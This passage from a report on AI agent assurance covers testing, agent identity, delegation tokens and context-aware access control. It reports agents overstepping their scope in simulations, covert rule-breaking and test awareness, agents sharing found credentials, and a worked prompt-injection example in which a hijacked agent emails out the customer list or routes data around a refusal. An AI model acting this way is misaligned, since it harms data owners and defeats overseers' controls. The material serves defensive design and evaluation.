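The private schemes have similar requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls for monitoring AI systems in operation and for keeping event logs. AIUC-1 requires logging an agent's actions and outputs well enough to support an investigation. In its filing, AIUC recommends recording each tool call with its parameters and results, the permissions the agent used, and any human approval. It advises against relying on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

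These duties can still miss problems that a change to one system causes in another. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The supplier of the risk estimator recalibrates it on more recent patients, following a plan that its original assessment covered. The estimates improve, and the change is probably not substantial. But the alarm system now receives scores from a different distribution, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. A supplier who monitors only the risk estimator would not detect this.

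### What testing can find

An assessor can test an agent before deployment even if nobody can list its actions in advance. The assessor can run the agent many times and count what it does, including actions that nobody asked for. Kaptein and colleagues argue that design-time verification is impossible because an agent has no single behaviour to verify. They are right that an assessor cannot prove how an agent will behave, but testing does not require such a proof.

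The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to stop misuse for hacking, were switched off. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they rely on. Nobody had requested the attack, and its targets were outside the model's assigned scope. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

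How many runs would it take to notice such a problem? If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one attack by Astra in ten runs is

1 − (1 − 0.292)¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

For Sol the same calculation gives 0.48, so a tester who stopped after ten runs would miss the problem about half the time. Testing is good at finding common faults, including ones that nobody predicted, but finding rare faults takes many more runs.

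Test results can also change decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is the best recent argument against relying only on runtime evidence. OpenAI learned of the problem before any customer had given the model access to real systems, while a company that waited for evidence from public use would have learned of it only after customers had been harmed.

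A bad result is easier to act on than a good one. If a model leaves its scope in a simulation, the developer knows that it can do so, which is reason enough to hold it back or restrict it. The exact rate matters less, and it may not carry over to deployment. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with cyber safeguards, so 29.2% is not the rate for the product that customers use. A developer who approves a model after a clean result has to assume that it will also behave well in conditions that the testers did not create.

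### When results fail to carry over

Assessors often accept that their judgements cover only the versions and conditions they examined. UMass Chan Medical School, which assesses AI for medical education, limits its findings to the version and configuration it evaluated and states that it gives no assurance of future performance. AIUC holds that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a company adequately controls the agent built on it.

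How often an agent oversteps can depend on its harness as well as its model. The Qwen model that Cao and colleagues tested overstepped far less often in a harness that plans first. Changing the model can matter just as much. In AISI's simulation, Astra's rate of out-of-scope attacks was more than four times Sol's. Part of that gap may reflect skill, since a weaker model might attempt the same attack and fail to complete it. But a company that upgrades its agent gets the new model's skill along with its inclination to overstep, so it cannot assume that a newer model is safer.

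A test result can also become outdated while the agent stays the same, because attackers improve. NIST gave an early demonstration of this in January 2025, in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet using AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks, such as office work and banking, with prompt injections planted in the data. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Red-teamers, playing attackers, then developed new attacks against this model, and the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating each attack 25 times also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

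That model is now long out of date, but later work found the same pattern in defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Most had come with reports of near-zero attack success. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A developer who tests only against known attacks therefore learns how the agent copes with an attacker who has not studied it.

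Even without a determined attacker, tests can make a system look safer than it is if its designer also writes the test cases. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) studied a control for coding agents that permits a file change only if every applicable safety check passes. He then had a model from another vendor write 124 new cases blind. The control let through 35 of the 79 that contained a planted fault. Zabolotnii attributes these misses to missing checks, since a system cannot respond to a danger it has no check for, however strictly it combines the checks it has. The cases are synthetic, so the 44% miss rate does not predict the rate in real deployments, but it does show why an assessor should write some of the cases without the designer's help.

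A model may also behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also remarked more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers intervened on the reasoning, they found that these remarks made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognising tests, and would disappear when it believed that its actions were real.

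Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document published with the model in September 2025, that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, misbehaviour increased in some cases. The model may recognise tests more often than this figure suggests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Recognition could also make a model's behaviour look worse in testing than it would be in deployment, if the model treats an obvious simulation as a game and attempts things that it would not do to a real company.

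None of this affects tests of controls that operate outside the model. A mail server's block on outside addresses works whether or not the model infers that it is being watched. Test results for such controls carry over better than results about a model's conduct, which matters a great deal when the model changes.

### Certified on Monday, a new model on Tuesday

Suppose the vendor of the report agent receives an AIUC-1 certificate on Monday and replaces the underlying model on Tuesday. The certificate still accurately describes what the assessors found, but the sales director wants to know which findings apply to the agent with the new model.

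Findings about the old model's own conduct do not carry over to the new one. These include how often the model falls for a prompt injection, invents a figure or strays from its task. The new model may do better or worse on each, and nobody will know until someone tests it. The difference between Sol and Astra is a reason not to assume that the old numbers are roughly right.

Findings about components that the vendor did not change are much more likely to still hold. For example, the agent still has no payroll credential, the mail server still blocks outside addresses, the logs still record each tool call, and the same person is still responsible if something goes wrong. Similarly, CERRE explains that under the European Commission's guide to EU product rules, a manufacturer who has substantially modified a product does not need to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect.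 AIUC also generally prefers targeted reassessment, if someone can show which parts the change did not affect.

That proviso is harder to meet than it sounds, because some controls work only in combination with the model. A filter tuned to the old model's phrasing may miss the same leak in the new model's words, much as the hospital's alarms depended on another system's scores. If the evidence for a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine the agent, is that Monday's model failed to get out, a more capable model could find an existing hole. The mail server's rule is safer because it does not depend on the sender's ability, although this still assumes that email is the agent's only way to reach an outsider.

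The schemes differ in how soon they would require a check. Under AIUC-1's July text, the vendor documents which changes need formal review and must test the system internally before deploying them. If the vendor's list includes model replacements, the vendor's own staff will have tested the new model before the director uses it, but outside testers might not test it for up to three months. AIUC's filing lists a change of model first among the changes that should prompt reassessment, but that list is advice to the Board about what financial institutions should do and does not determine when an AIUC-1 certificate lapses.

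HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, has a more explicit process. When a certified organisation reports a possible significant change, HITRUST reviews it and may ask the outside assessor to identify which requirements need reassessing. Under a draft HITRUST requirement, the organisation would also have to document, test and approve every model change before deployment, and read the supplier's release notes when it upgrades to a newer version.

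Zabolotnii proposes the strictest rule, but it covers a reviewer's approval of a single action, not a certificate. The approval applies to particular versions of the rules, components, inputs and outputs, and becomes invalid if any of them changes before the agent acts. This suits a medication order, which a clinician can review again within minutes. The rule would be unworkable for certificates. If every new model required another four-to-eight-week audit, a vendor who upgraded monthly would spend most of the year without a valid certificate, and might keep an old model with known weaknesses to avoid this.

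It would be better for the vendor to keep Monday's model running while outside testers repeat the behavioral tests on its replacement, and to switch only if the results are acceptable. The findings about unchanged controls could be kept, except those that depended on the old model's abilities. This would cost more than a quarterly visit but far less than a new audit, and it would close the three-month gap.

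It would work only if the vendor knew about the change. Many vendors rent their models from another company, which may update a model without changing its name. AIUC therefore wants institutions to keep evidence that their suppliers must notify them of changes. The sales director has the same problem one step further down the supply chain. To know whether Monday's results apply to the report she receives on Tuesday, she needs a record of which model version produced that report, and the record can come only from the run itself.

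## Agent authentication: what a verified identity proves

A record of which model version produced a report is useful only if it belongs to the right run of the right agent. That requires authentication, establishing which agent is making a request. Authorization is the separate decision about whether that agent may do what it asks. Many early deployments don't authenticate the agent, because the quickest way to get an agent working is to give it a person's password.

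### Borrowed credentials

Suppose the sales director gives the report agent her own login, and the mail server's log later shows that her account sent 4,000 customer names to an outside address at 14:07. She may have sent them herself, the agent may have sent them by mistake or because it followed instructions on a web page, or a thief may have found the password in the agent's settings and used it. The log entry would be the same in each case, so the company wouldn't know whom to question or what to fix. The director couldn't prove her innocence, and if she did send the names, she could blame the agent. This setup lacks what security engineers call non-repudiation, which is proof of who did something, strong enough that the person cannot plausibly deny it.

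The OpenID Foundation sets standards for online login. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written by a group at the foundation, describes agents using people's logins in high-stakes work. Members of the group reported that AI assistants at private equity firms log in as partners to examine possible mergers, and that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These are anecdotes, and the response doesn't estimate how common the practice is. The group also says that shared logins make stolen accounts harder to detect, because rate limits and anomaly detection assume that only one actor uses each account. If an agent has spent a month querying databases at 3 a.m. under a director's login, an intruder doing the same would look normal.

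Long-lived API keys also fail to prove who is calling. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to a service, which accepts it from anyone who holds it, as it does a bearer token. NIST warns that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and shared access information with one another, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. A service that checks only whether a credential is valid cannot tell such an agent from the credential's owner.

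The longer a credential lasts, the more a thief can do with it. The OpenID Foundation group has seen production systems that store tokens for agents that last four months, and it recommends that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes. At 3,000 calls an hour, a thief could make 250 calls with a token that lasts five minutes and almost nine million with one that lasts four months.

The usual remedy is to give the agent its own identity. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, distinguishes a job for the business from a task for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets does a job for the business and acts only under its own name. The report agent does a task for the director, so each of its requests should carry both names, and it should be able to do only what both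 the agent and the director are allowed to do.

### One request, step by step

In a well-built system, the report agent needs an identity that does not depend on a stored password before the harness sends its query for third-quarter revenue by customer. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a set of open standards for giving identities to workloads, which are running pieces of software, and SPIRE is a program that implements those standards. An administrator registers details about the report agent in advance, such as the software package it runs from and the system account it runs under.

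When the harness starts, it requests an identity from a SPIRE helper program on the same machine. (SPIRE's documentation calls this helper an "agent", but it involves no AI.) A central SPIRE server has already verified which machine the helper is on. The helper uses the operating system to identify the calling process and compares that process with the registered descriptions. If one matches, the helper returns a signed certificate with the report agent's name. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and SPIRE renews it automatically. The harness therefore needs no initial secret that somebody could copy out of a file.

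The certificate identifies the software making the request but doesn't show that the director approved it. She gives her approval through OAuth 2.0, a 2012 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The harness sends her to the company's authorization server, where she logs in, sees which rights the agent is requesting and approves them. The server then issues the harness an access token for those rights, which OAuth calls scopes. The agent never sees her password. OpenID Connect, a protocol built on OAuth, adds a standard way to identify who logged in.

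That token may work with several tools, so the harness trades it for a narrower one. Under the IETF's Token Exchange standard of 2020, the harness sends the authorization server the director's token along with proof of its own identity, which can be its SPIFFE credential if the server accepts those. The standard allows the server to respond in two ways. It can issue a token that names only the director, which is called impersonation and brings back the problem of the borrowed login. Or it can issue one that names both parties, which is called delegation. A delegated token for the report agent might contain these fields:

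| Field | Value | What the tool server learns |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The sales director | For whom the agent is acting |
| Actor | The report agent | Which agent is acting |
| Audience | The customer-data server | Which server should accept the token |
| Scope | Read revenue by customer | What the agent may do there |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue | When to stop accepting the token |
| Confirmation | A fingerprint of the agent's public key | Who may present the token |

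The authorization server signs the token, so nobody can change a field without invalidating the signature.

The confirmation field, part of a 2023 IETF standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), prevents a thief from using a stolen token. The harness generates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private key secret. With each request, it signs a short statement containing the time, a unique identifier, the request's method and address, and a fingerprint of the token. The server checks this signature against the key named in the token. Someone who copies the token from a log cannot produce the signature without the private key.

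Finally, the harness sends the query to a tool server over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools and data, which Anthropic released in 2024. MCP relies on OAuth, so the tool server checks the authorization server's signature on the token, then the token's expiry, scope and audience. It must reject a token meant for another server. If the checks pass, it runs the query, using its own credential for the database because it may not pass on the agent's token.

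Many deployments omit some of this. MCP does not require servers to use authorization, and a tool server running on the user's own machine normally takes its credentials from that machine's settings. In the November 2025 version of the protocol, the client sends an ordinary bearer token, so DPoP helps only if both the client and the server add it.

DPoP's signed statement proves that the agent's key was used for some call, but not which one. An MCP client sends all its calls for a given server to one address and puts the tool's name and parameters in the request body, which the statement does not cover. The statements for a small revenue query and an export of the whole customer list therefore differ only in their time and identifier.

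Somebody also has to create the agent's accounts beforehand and remove them afterwards. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) is a standard for doing this across many systems at once. Booth and colleagues note that SCIM could help a firm update and revoke its agents' identities, though it provides neither authentication nor authorization. If nobody revokes the report agent's identity when the company retires the agent, that identity becomes orphaned. Biometric Update reports that the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, lists this as a risk for AI agents.

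### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the report agent hands the search for competitors' prices to a specialist pricing agent, which needs to know which products the company sells most. The report agent could forward its own token, but Thakker warns that the token could then be stolen at every hop. With DPoP, the pricing agent could not use the token anyway. The pricing agent could instead use its own broad credentials, but it might then become a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority can misuse by sending it requests. If the pricing agent can read every sales record and answers whoever asks, anyone who can reach it can in effect read those records too.

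Token exchange offers a better way. The authorization server can issue a new token that still names the director as subject, names the pricing agent as the current actor and lists the report agent inside it as the previous one. The server can also reduce the rights at each hop, much as Tripathi and colleagues' rule does for tools, but with the director's own rights included. If D is the set of things the director may do, and A and B are the corresponding sets for the report agent and the pricing agent, the new token should permit at most

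D ∩ A ∩ B

This is the set of actions all three may take, so adding another agent to the chain cannot enlarge it. The standard makes this restriction possible but does not guarantee it, because the authorization server's policy determines which rights go into the new token.

The intersection rule is sometimes too strict. The director may be entitled to know her department's total wage bill but not anyone's salary. A payroll agent could add up the salaries and return only the total, but the rule would not let it read them on her behalf. The firm would have to let the agent use its own authority and trust it to disclose nothing else. The agent would then be a deputy again, and somebody would have to check its answers.

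Even when the chain of names is complete, the Token Exchange standard requires the receiving server to ignore earlier actors when deciding on access. A company that wants to refuse any request that has passed through an outsider's agent therefore needs a rule beyond the standard. An agent can also keep its access after a grant is cancelled. If the director withdraws her approval while the pricing agent is working, a server that checks tokens by their signatures alone will accept that agent's token until it expires.

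The difficulties grow when a chain of agents crosses company boundaries. The OpenID Foundation group describes a request that passes from a person to a personal agent, a specialist agent and then an external service's agent. The request may identify only "Agent D" to the last service, with no record of the person or the agents in between. That service also needs a way to check whether the token's issuer can be trusted, and companies often handle this by keeping lists of approved issuers by hand. The group recommends automating the check with signed descriptions that can be traced to an authority both sides accept, and suggests OpenID Federation, the foundation's own specification, as one suitable standard.

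Standards bodies are working on several of these gaps. Rich Authorization Requests, an IETF standard, replaces broad scopes with detailed ones, such as permission to email three named people. In its August post, NIST described two other efforts as emerging standards. One is the IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). The other, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, would let a company's login system confirm an employee's identity to another company's authorization server. Transaction Tokens, a further IETF proposal, would carry the context of the original request through the whole chain and help ensure that rights narrow along the way. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN specification standardises how a system requests a decision from a separate policy engine.

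Experts disagree about whether extending existing standards will be enough. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST's Ryan Galluzzo, speaking at the Authenticate 2026 conference, said the community was divided between evolving those standards and making a more radical break, with the larger camp preferring evolution.

### NIST's attempt to put the pieces together

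NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is working out how organisations can apply these standards to agents. Its February 2026 concept paper consists largely of questions. Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity must include, and whether that information should be fixed or last only as long as a task. They ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how it can prove its authority for a specific action. They also ask how to tie an agent's actions to a person's approval, how to keep tamper-proof logs of those actions, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. A particularly awkward question for permissions is how to determine whether a user may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources.

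Galluzzo said standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins this kind of work. The paper drew around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments.

NIST followed on 27 August with its post on weak identity practices. It criticises shared credentials, long-lived keys, broad permissions and running agents under a user's local account, where an agent can impersonate the user. It also warns against asking people to approve so many requests that they stop reading them. A less obvious danger comes from elicitation, an MCP feature that lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. If the user supplies a password in response, the agent is again using borrowed credentials, however well the company set up the agent's own identity.

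Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published ten tenets with three co-authors on 27 October. As Biometric Update summarises them, the tenets cover these areas:

- Identity: every agent is accountable in its own right, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and traceable to whoever launched it.
- Access: an agent's rights are minimal, temporary and revocable.
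- Decisions: the rules about what an agent may do stay separate from the agent's own choices about what to try.
- People: humans become involved when the stakes rise.
- Records: the agent's actions go into a trail that it cannot alter and that shows any tampering.

NIST intends organisations to use the tenets together, in proportion to the risk. Stopping a confused deputy, for example, requires delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Delegation chains are a likely gap, since a service at the end of a chain often cannot trace a request to whoever started it. The tenets are therefore goals for builders, and a vendor who claims to meet all ten should have to explain how.

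NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI" because a September 2026 executive order prescribes the term for federal agencies. The new term does not indicate how capable the systems are. NCCoE's current project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI agents" for the same office and software agents that the concept paper called AI agents.

The project is unfinished. The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments on its concept paper and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. In September it outlined a demonstration of agent identity in a software development setting, FedScoop reports. The project has also widened since the concept paper, which set aside agents from untrusted outside sources. The tenets cover consumers' agents as well as companies' own. Consumers' agents are a harder problem because a company has little control over them and may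 not be able to tell an agent from the customer if the two share a login. The final product will be a practice guide with example systems built in the NCCoE's laboratory.

### A verified agent reads a malicious page

When all of these checks work, authentication and delegation establish which registered software sent a request, for whom, and with which delegated rights. The action may still be unwise or not what the director intended, and the agent may still be acting on somebody else's instructions.

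Suppose the report agent has its SPIFFE certificate, a delegated token and a DPoP key, and it opens a competitor's web page containing the instruction for AI systems to copy the customer list to an outside address. The model follows it. The harness requests the customers' names, which the agent has the right to read because the director asked for revenue by customer. The signature is genuine, the token is current, and the audience and scope are correct, so the tool server returns the names. The harness then emails them out using a token that permits email, and the mail server's checks pass too. The log accurately records that the report agent, acting for the sales director, sent a message at 14:07.

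The director authorised the agent to send email, but she did not authorise this particular email, and the token does not record the difference. Requesting a fresh token after the agent has read the page would not help, because the authorization server can identify the agent and the rights requested, but not what prompted the agent to send the email.

If the web page told the agent to post its token to the attacker's site, DPoP would prevent the attacker from using the stolen token. But an attacker who can instruct the agent doesn't need to steal the token, because the harness will sign any request the model produces. Thakker similarly argues that neither short-lived credentials nor proxies that add credentials on the agent's behalf prevent a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access. Caulfield of Cisco, which sells an identity system for agents, acknowledged the problem to VentureBeat: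 "Agents read the wrong website or email, and their intentions can just change overnight."

An attacker is not even necessary, since the account-reconciling agent that Computer Weekly describes strayed from its purpose with a valid identity.

The rule that limits the agent's email to three named colleagues would have stopped the leak. Authentication helps enforce that rule, because the mail server must identify the sending agent before it can apply that agent's limit.

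The director could sign her request to distinguish her words from a stranger's, and the harness could verify her signature, but the model would still read her request and the web page as one body of text. In an ordinary harness, the resulting tool call does not show which of them prompted it. Booth and colleagues list tracking the origin of prompts and data among the areas their project might explore, so that systems could consider it when deciding what an agent may do. At Authenticate 2026, Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells biometric checks, raised the problem of agents that present a valid passkey, a replacement for a password, when nobody has verified what the user specifically intended. Another approach, asking the user to confirm the action, would address that problem, but only if the user reads the confirmation request properly.

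Authentication is just as limited for tool servers, which supply the tool descriptions that the model reads. The OpenID Foundation group describes how a server offering a random fact of the day could behave well at first and later start stealing data. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated similar attacks that extracted login keys and configuration files through Claude Desktop and Cursor, two widely used AI applications. Verifying the server's identity would not have revealed the change, because the server would still be the one the user had approved.

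### Why observations need a name attached

An agent's identity is little evidence of whether its actions were good, but nobody can learn much about an agent without knowing its identity. Suppose a firm's ten agents share one API key and make 1,000 calls each, and the log shows ten violations, an overall rate of 0.1%. Each agent may break a rule once in a thousand calls, or nine may be faultless while the tenth breaks a rule in 1% of its calls. The log fits both explanations equally well, so the firm has no grounds for judging any one of the agents. It can still prevent further harm by revoking the key, but that stops all ten agents, including any that did nothing wrong.

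Separate names solve this only if each name refers to the right thing. A SPIFFE name identifies a process that matched a registered description, so two runs of the report agent can share a name, and so can copies on different machines. If the vendor rents its model from another company, the model runs elsewhere, and replacing it on Tuesday doesn't change the name. The OpenID Foundation group notes that agents with the same model can also behave very differently in different contexts, and that current systems have no standard way to represent this. Kantara uses "identity drift" for a related problem, in which an agent's capabilities change but its authorization doesn't.

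A new name for every run would avoid mixing up versions, but then no agent would have a history. This tradeoff is why it matters whether identity information is fixed or lasts only for one task, a question NIST asked in February. A sensible answer is to record both a stable name for the report agent and an identifier for each run that is linked to the versions of the model, prompt and tools. The director could then separate reports from before and after Tuesday's change. For a rented model, though, the harness can record only the version that the supplier reports.

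It also matters who keeps the log in which the name appears. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, criticises October guidance from NIST and two other US agencies on incidents during AI training and evaluation. The guidance recommends monitoring the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, but omits identity records such as tokens and OAuth grants. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents and can observe the model and harness directly. A company that buys its agent from a vendor may not be able to do this, so the article advises it to rely on the logs of the systems that the agent acts on, because the agent does not write them. For the sales director, that means the mail server's log. But the mail server can record only the identity that the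 harness presents, so if the agent uses her login, even this independent log will show her name.

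## Context-aware access: deciding each request afresh

Under context-aware access, a system decides afresh whether to authorize each request, using current facts about the agent, the task, the data and the surroundings. The report agent presents the same identity whether it emails a colleague or leaks the customer list by email. To tell the two emails apart, the system needs other facts, such as who the recipient is and what the agent has just read.

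### From the firewall to zero trust

Companies used to put a firewall around their internal network and trust most of what was inside it. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, explained that Google was abandoning this approach because an attacker who gets past the firewall can fairly easily access everything behind it. Google moved its corporate applications onto the internet and stopped treating a connection from the office as a reason to grant access.

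NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, from 2020, turned the approach into general guidance. Under zero trust, a system never accepts a request merely because it comes from the company's own network or because an earlier request was acceptable. NIST compares the older practice of trusting everyone inside the network to an airport terminal, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted. Zero trust shrinks the trusted area by moving the checks as close as possible to each resource.

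NIST's definition refers to decisions "per request", but one of its tenets grants access per session and accepts that the system may have evaluated the requester only "sometime recently". NIST also calls for monitoring during the session, with fresh authorisation when the company's policy requires it. The difference between per-request and per-session checks is small for an office worker, but an agent's session can include thousands of steps, and the agent could read a malicious web page at any of them. If a system authorises the report agent's session at 09:55 and a page hijacks the agent at 10:05, every later email relies on a check made before the attack. Agents therefore need a check at each consequential action.

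### The parts of a decision

NIST separates the enforcement point from the policy decision point, which decides whether to grant a request. For the report agent, the enforcement point could be a gateway in front of the mail server, and the decision point could be a policy engine on another machine. One engine can then apply the same rules to email, databases and web traffic. But NIST warns that an entire enterprise could stop functioning if its decision point became unreachable.

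The engine bases each decision on facts called signals. NIST's list includes the request itself, records about the requester, the state of its device and software, the requirements of the resource, and reports of current attacks. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google used signals. A component called the Trust Inferer gave each device a trust tier, using dozens of details such as whether the disk was encrypted. Each resource had a minimum tier. A laptop without some minor patches might lose access to certain business applications, while an infected one might reach only repair services. A central engine allowed or refused each request based on the tier and on facts available only at that moment, such as a fresh two-factor login.

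Google therefore computed much of each decision in advance. The system could still decide each request afresh as long as the stored facts were current, and Osborn and colleagues report that updates typically took less than a second. Wrong facts caused more trouble, since a typing error in the inventory could lock an employee out. Refusals also became harder to explain as exceptions accumulated. Rules for agents also depend on accurate labels for data.

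NIST also distinguishes two ways of combining signals. A criteria-based system grants a request only if it meets every condition. A score-based system adds up weighted signals and grants requests above a threshold. Suppose a company gives a weight of 0.4 to a verified identity, 0.3 to unmodified agent software and 0.3 to a known recipient, with a threshold of 0.6. A hijacked report agent sending the customer list to a stranger scores

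0.4 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.7

and the email goes out. A system that required all three would refuse it. Prompt injection doesn't affect the agent's identity or its software, so in a score those two signals can outweigh the one that reveals the attack.

### One email, decided twice

Suppose the report agent asks to send an email at 10:00 on Tuesday, and in a later run asks to send another at 03:00 on Wednesday. These are the signals for each:

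| Signal | Tuesday, 10:00 | Wednesday, 03:00 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and principal | Report agent, for the sales director | The same | Signed token |
| Action | Send email | The same | The request |
| Recipient | A colleague in finance | An address new to the company | The request, compared with the company's list of contacts |
| Data read in this run | Regional totals | Customer names | The database server's log |
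| Task | Quarterly report | The same | A record made when the director started the run |
| Time | Working hours | Night | The engine's clock |

A plain permission to send email would allow both. The company has instead written a rule with four lines, and the engine applies the first line that fits:

1. If the agent has read restricted data and the recipient is unknown, refuse.
2. If the recipient is unknown, hold the email and ask the director.
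3. If the agent has read restricted data and the recipient has no clearance for it, narrow the request by sending only a link to the report, which opens for people with clearance.
4. Otherwise, allow.

The engine allows Tuesday's email under the last line and refuses Wednesday's under the first. If Wednesday's run had read only regional totals, the second line would have applied and the director would have decided whether to allow the email.

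The rule doesn't depend on the time of day. In one of NIST's examples, an accountant who normally works office hours must give stronger proof of identity when trying to reach the financial system in the middle of the night from an unrecognised location. That makes sense for people, but an agent may be working at 03:00 because somebody scheduled it. For an agent, the time mostly indicates whether anyone is around to notice a mistake. SC Media reports that Saviynt, which sells identity security, gives much the same reason for limiting an agent's updates of customer records to business hours. If the report agent's email is held overnight, it has to wait until morning for the director's answer.

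After a refusal, the harness can stop the run or return the refusal to the model like any other tool result. A demonstration on HackerNoon takes the second approach, using the OpenClaw agent with Cedar, a language for writing access policies. The policy engine checks every tool call, and the agent receives each refusal with its reason and sometimes a hint about what might be allowed. The agent can then choose a safer step, seek approval or give up. The report agent, for example, might send the report to the director and let her forward it.

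Hints about why a request was refused keep one refusal from ruining a long job, but a hijacked agent can use them too. If it learns that a request was refused because the recipient was unknown, it might try to put the customer names into the address of a web page and request that page. NIST warns that agents may probe several paths to a goal even without an attacker. The same rule therefore has to cover every route by which data can leave the company, and repeated refusals should end the run. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works with a few simple policies, but it doesn't measure how often agents look for a way around a refusal.

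### Standards that carry the facts

The engine gets its facts from several systems, such as the login service, the database and the mail gateway. The standards for transferring these facts differ mainly in when the facts become fixed.

Rich Authorization Requests fix the terms of access when the director gives her approval. The harness submits a structured description of the action, the type of data and the permitted recipients. The mail server can read exactly what she approved from the resulting token, but nothing about what the agent has done since.

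*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a service inside a company that issues a signed token containing the details of one request when the transaction begins. Each program that handles the request passes the token on unchanged. In the paper's example, a customer orders 100 Microsoft shares, and a compromised program further along cannot change the recorded quantity without invalidating the signature. Anyone who copies the token can reuse it until it expires, unless the receiving programs keep track of the tokens they have already seen, so it lasts minutes at most.

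This could help against the malicious web page. If the token lists the permitted recipients before the agent opens any page, the mail server can check each email's recipients against a list that the page cannot alter. But the token cannot record that the agent has since read the customer list. The July 2026 text is still a draft, and it leaves each program to decide whether the token's contents justify a request.

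*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes that each token also record which agent started the chain, which is acting now and how many handovers have taken place. The token service would issue a replacement token at each handover, so a company could refuse requests that had passed through too many agents. The basic additions would not show what an agent read between handovers. This is one person's proposal, and no IETF working group has adopted it.

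AuthZEN is a standard for sending facts about a request at the moment of decision. Its specification, *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), defines how an enforcement point submits the request to a decision point and receives the verdict. For Wednesday's email, the gateway would send the subject (the report agent), the action (send), the resource (the outside address) and the context (the agent has read restricted data). According to Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN*, the response can go beyond allowing or refusing the request and indicate that the user must log in again or that the system should mask certain fields. The standard covers the format of these messages but cannot ensure that the gateway has found out what the agent read.

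Facts can also change between requests. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one service notify another of a security event, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines events such as a revoked session or a changed credential. If the director withdraws her approval while the pricing agent is working, the login service can notify the tool servers, which can end the agent's access without waiting for its token to expire. The agent keeps its access for the short time the message takes to arrive, and the servers still have to act on it.

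### What vendors offer

Large vendors have begun to sell these controls for agents. In December 2025, Amazon announced a policy service for AgentCore, its platform for running agents, that checks tool calls against Cedar policies at a gateway. A month earlier, Microsoft previewed an extension of Conditional Access, its context-based login control, to agents. In that preview, Conditional Access checked an agent's request for a token, so a company would need a further check on what the agent did with the token.

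Saviynt gives a more ambitious description of its own gateway, which SC Media reports can consider whom the agent is acting for, what that person is allowed to do, the agent's intended purpose and current risks. In the company's example, a user wants her own sales opportunities from Salesforce, and the agent tries to download everyone's and filter them afterwards. Saviynt says its gateway can stop such a request. Only the vendor makes this claim, and the article gives no rate of missed violations or false alarms.

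The system around a gateway can also undermine it. *From an Entra Sign-In to an Agent Session* (Stevens, 2026) describes an agent on Google's Agent Runtime whose users log in through Microsoft. The agent never receives the employee's login token. A backend program checks the token and passes the agent a user ID and a task, and the policy check relies on both. Any other program with permission to call the agent could supply a different task, and the check would then apply that task's rules without reporting an error. Stevens found that many more roles had this permission than he expected.

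### Which facts an attacker can change

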